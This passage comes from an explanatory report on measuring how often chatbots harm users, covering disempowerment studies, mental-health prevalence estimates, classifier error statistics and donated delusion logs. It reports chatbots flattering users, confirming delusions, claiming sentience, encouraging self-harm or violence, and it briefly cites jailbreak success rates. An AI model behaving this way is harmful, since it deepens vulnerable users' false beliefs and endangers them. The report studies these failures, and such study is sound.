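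Comparing the versions "at equal time spent" weakens even the randomised results, because the version affected how long people used it. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may differ from someone who spends ten minutes a day with a voice designed to hold their attention, so the comparison brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed.

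According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were surprised that voice mattered so little and that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Participants who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and the more participants used it, the further their socialising fell (−0.22). The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so these results don't establish the cause. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbot use may replace time with friends, or something else, such as a bad month, may make people both use chatbots more and socialise less.

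The trial's "heavy use" was light compared with that of people who get into serious trouble. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas some of the users Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants ended the month a little less lonely and socialising a little less, but the holidays could explain those changes as well as ChatGPT could. More than 60% of recruits did not finish, so the results may not hold for people who give up on a chatbot or on a study.

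Fang and colleagues found that, among people who spent longer with the chatbot, those given impersonal topics were more dependent on it than those who could choose their own. They suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions rather than comfort, though they did not test this. A company that searched its logs only for loneliness and affection would miss these users.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

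*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and two outside groups, is about reliance on a chatbot's judgement. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't match their values. In an example from Anthropic's summary, a user asks whether their partner is manipulative. Claude might distort the user's picture of reality by agreeing without question, their values by telling them to put self-protection before communication, or their actions by writing an angry message that they send unchanged.

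The researchers drew the categories partly from the data. They had a model summarise anything in conversations that related to autonomy or power, clustered the summaries, and then wrote fixed definitions. They applied these definitions to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for all three kinds of distortion.

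| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

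The last column can exceed the one before it because the researchers looked for these signs in both moderate and severe cases. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for reality distortion would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

The cases were more common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and about 5% on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Anthropic's 2026 guidance study found a similar pattern. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), sycophancy appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall,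 but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

In one severe cluster, users told Claude they suspected they were being followed or watched, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude agreed that users were prophets or gods. Claude seldom invented a false belief and far more often endorsed one the user already held. The user then returned with a bigger one. In the more mundane cases involving users' actions, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

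Sharma and colleagues had written a scale for "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as a master, guru or parent. Clustering showed that it also flagged some conversations they had not been looking for, in which the user was the master and required Claude to act as a servant. They count this as a classifier error, but they think it might harm people in another way, by inflating their sense of their own authority.

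The users in these conversations usually sought Claude's answers actively, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and usually accepted them. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough. It also says that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss a pattern that builds up over many.

### Why the study measures potential and not harm

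A transcript leaves out what users do after the chat and seldom shows what they value, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the patient's medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates a potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient loses anything depends on how the doctor behaves and what the patient wants. A man who asks Claude to write his break-up text may be handing over a decision that should be his, or he may just need help with writing.

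Some users came back and reported what had happened. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, acting on beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Most people in this second group still held those beliefs, so a search for regret would have missed them. The researchers think their counts of actual distortion are probably a minimum, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot.

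### Higher approval and a rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

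Users' approval was below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. The finding for value judgements is weak because the researchers found no confirmed case on which to check the classifier that detects them. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

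Ratings like these can shape later models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI traced its sycophantic update of April 2025 to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training had a similar bias. They took a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would probably like them, and used it to pick from up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged the problem in Claude, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings might have encouraged it.

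Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common during 2025. The rate rose sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Personal subjects also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

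The rise could also come from models improving in other ways. For example, 100 rated conversations might include 50 complaints about wrong answers and five conversations with disempowerment potential. If better models halve the complaints, 75 rated conversations remain, and the same five make up 6.7% of them instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, so their data don't establish that Claude became more disempowering in 2025.

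### Objections to the disempowerment study

When the study appeared, one reader objected that rates this low could be mostly classifier errors. This is a serious worry because the larger model marked only about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it rated, roughly 1%, as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly marked 1% of all the conversations it rated as severe, errors alone could produce the whole figure.

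The published checks are too small to rule this out. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model's ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a sample of 50, an error rate of 1% would probably produce one mistake or none. The first, cheaper model also made errors in the other direction, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The differences between subjects are more reliable, because scattered mistakes could not easily produce a gap between 8% and less than 1%.

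Another reader asked how often the different kinds of distortion occur together. Without knowing that, nobody can add the three rates to find how many conversations were affected, because one conversation could count in all three. For example, Claude might confirm that a husband is a narcissist, declare him a bad person and write the farewell letter.

People can also disagree about what counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is often reasonable, and that the high approval ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer rather than a short-sighted one. A critic raised the opposite concern, asking how the study would score good advice that slowly weakens a person's habit of deciding alone. It would probably rate most such conversations as harmless, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation on its own. Researchers would have to follow the same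 people for months to detect that kind of change.

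## Estimating how common a rare harm is

Classifier errors could also distort the best-known figures on chatbots and mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health emergency, or of unusual attachment to the chatbot, in a given week. It gives separate figures for messages.

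| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so the user shares correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI described the figures as initial estimates that could change materially, because the conversations are so rare that small differences in method have a large effect. It also said it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests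 for new models.

### Users, conversations or messages

The share of users is the natural measure of how many people may need help, while the share of messages better reflects how often the model has to answer someone in distress. Counting conversations suits harms that build up slowly, but the result depends on how people divide their chats. Dan's three months of meal planning might be one long conversation or ninety short ones. OpenAI's figures on suicide use a different definition for each unit, so the two shares in that row are not directly comparable.

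The estimate also depends on the period it covers. A weekly count of 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania is compatible with a yearly total of 560,000, if they are the same people every week, or about 29 million, if they are different people each week.

The share of users flagged is also more sensitive to classifier errors than the share of messages flagged, because each message a user sends is another chance for a mistake. ChatGPT's users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 22 per user per week. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the classifier wrongly flags 3 in every 100,000 harmless messages at random. It would then flag about 0.07% of healthy users each week, which is as large as OpenAI's entire figure for psychosis and mania. The same errors would account for less than a third of the flagged messages. Someone who sends 500 messages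 a week would have a 1.5% chance of a false flag, so heavy users would appear less healthy than light users even if they weren't.

Real errors tend to cluster in particular conversations, and OpenAI's post does not explain how the company derives its user figures from messages. The calculation therefore shows only that a tiny error rate would be enough to produce the 0.07%, not that the figure is wrong.

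### Why most flags can be false

Two measures describe how well a classifier separates cases from non-cases. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds good, but it performs badly when only 0.1% of users are true cases. Among 100,000 users, the results would look like this:

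| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 1.09% of users, about eleven times the true rate. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 8%. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of healthy users, but they outnumber true cases 999 to 1.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the true cases. The post doesn't report the system's precision or recall. But if 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.07%, so specificity must be at least about 99.93%. A company might reach that level by having a stronger model recheck every flag. Even then, a false-alarm rate of 0.035% would make half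 of the flags wrong. Missed cases would instead lower the estimate.

### Correcting for known errors

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged share consists of true cases that the classifier caught and non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

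The false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the company believes specificity is 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula gives (1.089% − 0.9%) / (90% − 0.9%), or 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the company assumes 98.9%, the result is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

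To estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 38,000 conversations that are not cases. An error in sensitivity matters less here. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 80% when it was actually 90%, its estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

The definition of a harm can greatly change the estimate of how common it is. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a later edition of WildChat. The share that counted was 0.21% under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person to explicitly seek help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% under a broad one, which included any conversation that touched on mental health. The broad figure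 is 23 times the strict one, so definitions alone could explain much of the disagreement between published estimates.

Two people labelled 370 random conversations to check the classifier, and a third settled their disagreements. The classifier's sensitivity was 87%, its specificity was 95%, and 67% of its flags were correct. A specificity of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is about as large as the broad estimate of 4.90%. Applying the correction to that estimate gives a result just below zero.

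The true share is clearly not zero, since the published percentages imply that the reviewers found about 39 real cases in the 370 conversations. They also imply that the classifier flagged nearly 14% of that sample, compared with 4.90% of the full collection. The check and the main count may have used different cut-offs, or the sample may have been unusual. Either way, the published margin of error for the broad figure, 4.84% to 4.95%, is far too narrow because it covers only sampling error, not labelling mistakes. The check also tested only whether a conversation concerned mental health, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the 0.21% figure.

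### Finding enough cases to count

A company could instead have people read a random sample, which would reduce its dependence on the classifier. If the harm is rare, they may find nothing. When n random users include no case, the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because, if the true share is p, the chance of finding no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n.

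If reviewers check 1,000 users and find no case, the harm could still affect up to 0.3% of users, which for ChatGPT in October 2025 would have meant 2.4 million people. Reviewers would have to check about 4,300 users without finding a case to rule out a rate of 0.07%, and 3 million to rule out a rate of one in a million. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every case they see, and if they miss half, the upper limit doubles.

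Stratified sampling can give a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading. The company sorts conversations into groups by how likely they are to contain the harm, and reads a larger share of the likelier group. Without a correction for this uneven sampling, the estimate would be far too high. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects it by counting each case found as 1 divided by the probability that its conversation was sampled. A case from a group sampled at 10% counts as 10 cases, and one from a group sampled at 0.1% counts as 1,000.

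In an invented example, a classifier gives high scores to 10,000 of 1,000,000 chats:

| Group | Chats | Share sampled | Chats read | Cases found | Each counts as | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The estimate is 4,000 cases, or 0.4% of all chats, and a single low-scoring chat accounts for a quarter of it. The estimate would have been 0.3% if the reviewers had picked a different low-scoring chat in its place, and 0.5% if they had found two cases in that group. Finding one case in 990 chats is compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,600 cases in the low-scoring group, so most of the uncertainty comes from that group, and further reading should focus on it. At a sampling rate of 1%, reviewers would expect to find about ten cases there, each counting as 100.

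If a company skips the low-scoring group because reviewing it turns up so few harms, it will never find the harms its classifier misses. Those include most of the harms nobody thought to train the classifier on.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The image-sharing site Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. Because the estimate is based on views, an image that a million people see affects it much more than one that hardly anyone opens.

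Pinterest's existing safety models first give each item a risk score. The system then draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its score, plus a small constant so that even the safest-looking items have some chance. A language model labels the sampled items according to a written policy, without using the risk score. Finally, the system divides each item's result by its selection probability, using the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which is closely related to Horvitz–Thompson but is designed for samples that can include the same item more than once.

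In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as choosing items by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the area, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

Sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power in a simulation, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate, much like the single chat in the invented example. A less accurate risk score also reduces precision, but it doesn't bias this kind of estimate. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the margin of error grew by up to 63%.

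Labelling errors bias the estimate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller's false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the violations it counts are false. They therefore tune the labelling prompt mainly to avoid false alarms. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. When the measured share jumps, they label the same items again and send the most influential ones to human experts. Some of these items reveal labelling mistakes or gaps in the policy, and others reveal new threats.

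Human labels also contain errors. In the two policy areas that Dobi and colleagues tested, a majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three language-model labels scored within 2 points of the single reviewer.

Pinterest also needs to know whether a change to the site makes people see more harmful content, but labelling a new sample for every A/B test would be too expensive. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sort items into buckets by model score and use the daily labelled sample to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to a category. For each experiment, they then only need to count the views in each bucket. For example, if 90% of views fall in a bucket where 1% of content belongs to the category and 10% fall in a bucket where 20%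 does, the category's overall share of views is 2.9%. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the result from direct labelling 92% of the time.

This shortcut is less reliable for measuring the size of a change. When Pinterest filtered one category more strictly, direct labelling showed a 19% drop and the shortcut showed a 27% drop. For a second category, the drops were 23.5% and 36%.

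A chatbot company could use the same methods, but it would have more trouble labeling cases. Reviewers can compare an image with a written rule, whereas a delusion may develop over weeks of chat and partly outside it. A new chatbot might also change what a given risk score means. For example, a classifier trained to detect one model's gushing replies might give low scores to equally harmful replies from a calmer model, and the old bucket estimates would no longer apply.

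Pinterest's figures correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which makes them a useful check on a reporting system that many people never use. But the company keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how common any of the violations are.

### Signs of illness and their causes

Even a perfect count of users with signs of psychosis would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, because some would have been ill anyway. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 3 people in 1,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, about 2.4 million of them would have schizophrenia, more than four times the 560,000 who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week.

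The figures on suicide are similar in this respect. According to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of that age group would have them in an average week. OpenAI's 0.15% covers planning and intent, which are rarer than thoughts, and its users come from many countries and age groups, so we can't tell from these two numbers whether users are better or worse off than other people. But the comparison suggests that OpenAI's figure would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had no effect.

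The background rates also don't rule out harm from the chatbot. If it had caused or worsened 2% of the 560,000 cases, it would have harmed about 11,000 people a week, far too few to be noticeable in the total.

Medical records cover patients whom clinicians have examined, but rates calculated from them have different denominators from rates based on chatbot usage. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. This figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's, although the researchers consider them consistent. It is a share of patients over more than three years,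 and it depends on a clinician having asked about chatbots and recorded the answer, whereas OpenAI's figures are shares of all users in a single week and of all messages.

Two rates can easily match by coincidence. PsyPost describes a Danish study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 with documented harm from chatbot use. That is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's weekly share for psychosis and mania. But the Danish cases also include suicidality and self-harm, and the patients were already in psychiatric care.

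An A/B test of two versions would give better evidence about cause, because if signs of psychosis were more common with one version, that version would be the likely reason. Detecting a 20% rise, from 0.07% to 0.084%, would take about 600,000 users in each group, which is feasible for a company of OpenAI's size. The company would have to make sure its classifier worked equally well on both versions, and it could hardly justify the test if it already suspected one version was dangerous.

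Logs are better suited to measuring how the model behaves. OpenAI estimates that its October update to GPT-5 produced 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations than the August version did. It estimates the same reduction for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. But the standards are partly a matter of opinion, because psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 replies from old and new models agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The ratings don't cover whether the users were ill.

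The rate of agreement between reviewers is also misleadingly high when what they are looking for is rare. McBain and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, but two people who each marked a random 10% of conversations would agree on about 82%, mostly ones that neither had marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

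### Estimating rare failures before release

Companies would prefer to know how often a model fails before anyone uses it. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt might produce 9,999 safe replies and one harmful one. Repeating the prompt is a slow way to estimate the rate of such a rare failure. By the rule of three, 500 tries without a harmful reply rule out only rates above 0.6%.

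*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes a way to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful replies are common, and sample from that. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model is to produce it, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's rate is then 20% divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. As in stratified sampling, the method samples where cases are common and then corrects for having done so. In tests of misuse and misaligned behaviour, its estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

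A newer method blends the original model with an unsafe version in varying proportions, measures how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model to distinguish requests it occasionally obeys from those it practically never does. The trend is an empirical pattern, so it may not hold for other models. Other researchers have studied many prompts together. They measured how the riskiest reply gets worse as the number of queries grows, and extrapolated to the far larger number expected after release.

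Methods that rely on an unsafe version of a model work best when that version fails in the same way as the original. If the unsafe version encourages fasting by writing out a schedule, while the original does it by praising the user's willpower, few of the unsafe version's samples will resemble the original's harmful replies.

The resulting rates apply to particular prompts and don't account for how often people send them. If the reply to a prompt goes wrong once in 10,000 tries, that will happen about once every 200 days if users send the prompt 50 times a day, and about 500 times a day if they send it 5 million times a day. The rates also don't account for the long conversation around a prompt or the sender's state of mind.

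Tests with simulated users are useful for comparing how often different models behave harmfully. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users, many of them designed to be difficult cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real mental health conversations to make the simulations more realistic. The percentages still don't measure how often this happens in real conversations, because users like the simulated ones are much rarer there.

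The error rate on a test of difficult conversations is easy to mistake for the error rate in ordinary use. ABC7 News reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The number appears to come from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which OpenAI's new model met the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and had warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

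## Public conversation datasets and donated chat logs

Outsiders can rarely check figures like OpenAI's because the companies keep the conversations private. Researchers can get real conversations by running a free chatbot and recording what people type, collecting chats that users have made public, or asking people to donate their chat histories. The public collections are large but contain few long conversations. The donated logs show in detail what happened to a few people who believe a chatbot harmed them.

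### Free chatbots that record their users

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of chatbot conversations that many later studies have used. The researchers offered two free chatbots, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm, in a second message, that the researchers could publish or share their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

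Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 language models or compare two side by side. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from about 210,000 IP addresses. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use and were not asked again. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default.

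### Shared links and public posts

ShareGPT was a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations. According to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), it gathered more than 400,000 conversations, of which 90,000 became a public dataset before the service shut down. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) treats use of the extension as consent to collection, although the extension also recorded user IDs.

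Chatbot companies now offer their own share buttons, which create a public web page containing the user's conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude by searching for the addresses of these pages in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%. The researchers point out that users created the links voluntarily, but someone who sends a link to a friend may not expect the conversation to end up in a research dataset.

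*@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 threads from the social media site X in which people talked publicly to the chatbot Grok.

### How the collection method changes the content

OpenAI offers a moderation tool that flags sexual, violent, hateful and similar messages. The share of user messages it flags differs greatly between collections:

| Collection | Whose conversations it contains | User messages flagged |
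|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | People who shared a chat through the extension | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | People who made a public link | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out and comparing models | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Anonymous users of a free chatbot | 6.05% |

The WildChat rate is almost 40 times the ShareGPT rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site with accounts. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged user messages were sexual. People who choose which chats to share probably leave out embarrassing ones. The rates aren't exactly comparable, because the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of 1,000 and the ShareChat figure comes from a later study.

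The topics also differ. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring both large collections, found a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which people wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages, probably submitted by script. They describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models.

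Alarming messages are hard to interpret. The moderation tool flagged 863 LMSYS conversations for self-harm, but some of those users may have been checking how a model would respond. A few users can also distort the totals. A prompt called "Narotica", used to get sexual content out of the chatbot, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users.

### Harm research with public logs

Public logs have been most useful for studying harms that are visible in a message or two. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed, and built a test from them. The tool's next version had an F1 score of 0.36 on this test, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. They also collected 50 real attempts to get around models' safety training and tried them on several models. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time with Llama 2, 34% with GPT-4 and 74% with Alpaca, an open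 model without safety training.

Because WildChat's conversations are dated, researchers can also use them to see the effect of a model update. In April and May 2023, the moderation tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' messages. The share of flagged replies then fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues believe this was mainly because of a model update that OpenAI released on June 27.

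More recent studies look for other problems in the same data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines 100,000 English WildChat conversations for failures, after removing those marked as explicit or as attempts to bypass safeguards. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studies users' hostility towards chatbots in 777,453 English LMSYS conversations. McBain and colleagues also used WildChat to estimate how often people discuss mental health, so their estimates describe visitors to a site for programmers better than they describe ChatGPT's users.

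Harms that develop slowly are much harder to find in these collections. The average WildChat conversation has about 2.5 exchanges, and only 3.7% have more than ten. ShareChat's conversations are longer, averaging 4.6 exchanges, with a few in the hundreds, but someone in the middle of a delusion may have no reason to make a public link.

### Donated logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, or whose relatives did. The researchers recruited some participants through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that runs a community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Its members consented to sharing these logs, and identifying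 details were removed before the researchers received them. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events in their chats, so those cases have evidence beyond the logs.

The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours, which they call codes. Examples include a user expressing isolation and a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, with the three preceding messages as context. A message counted as an example of a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and a few others.

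To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, taking ten that the model had flagged and ten random ones for each code. Three people judged each message. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566. People agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a version of kappa for several raters. But the model flagged too much, and the majority rejected 116 of the 299 labels it had assigned in this sample.

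The model flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. It flagged claims of sentience, or the capacity to feel, in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, and signs of sycophancy in more than 70%. The sentience figure is the most dependable of these, since people confirmed 13 of the 14 labels they checked. For delusional thinking, they confirmed 8 of 12 but also found two cases among eight unflagged messages, so the true share could be lower or higher than 15.5%. The model also flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages for telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance, but this label was much less reliable, as people confirmed only 4 of the 13 they checked.

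The logs also vary widely in length. One contains 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and another contains 125. A percentage of all messages would mostly reflect a few people, so the researchers' chart of the main categories averages across participants.

### How the conversations unfolded

Many of the conversations began with ordinary requests. One participant asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was discussing physics and concluded from the chatbot's incorrect explanation that they had invented a way to see the future. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it.

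Romantic interest and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest, and all of them treated the chatbot as a person at some point.

The beliefs also carried over from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into several new conversations and kept revising it. Studies that sample single conversations, as Anthropic's disempowerment study did, would miss this pattern.

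### Responses to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 about violence. Moore and colleagues then examined how the chatbots responded:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
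| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or enabled harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first, then endorsed retribution if he still wanted it. He was probably the participant who, according to the study's case summaries, wanted to kill OpenAI employees and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

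The percentages are less certain than the individual messages. The paper's summary and chart give the rate of encouraging violence as a third, but one passage gives it as 17%, possibly through confusion with the 16.7% rate for discouraging violence. The researchers also confirmed only the users' messages individually and relied on the model's labels for the chatbots' responses. In the check of 560 messages, people confirmed only three of the ten replies the model had labelled as enabling violence, and three of the ten labelled as enabling self-harm. The labels may be more accurate for replies straight after a real threat, but the true rates could be well below those in the table.

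### What 19 selected cases can show

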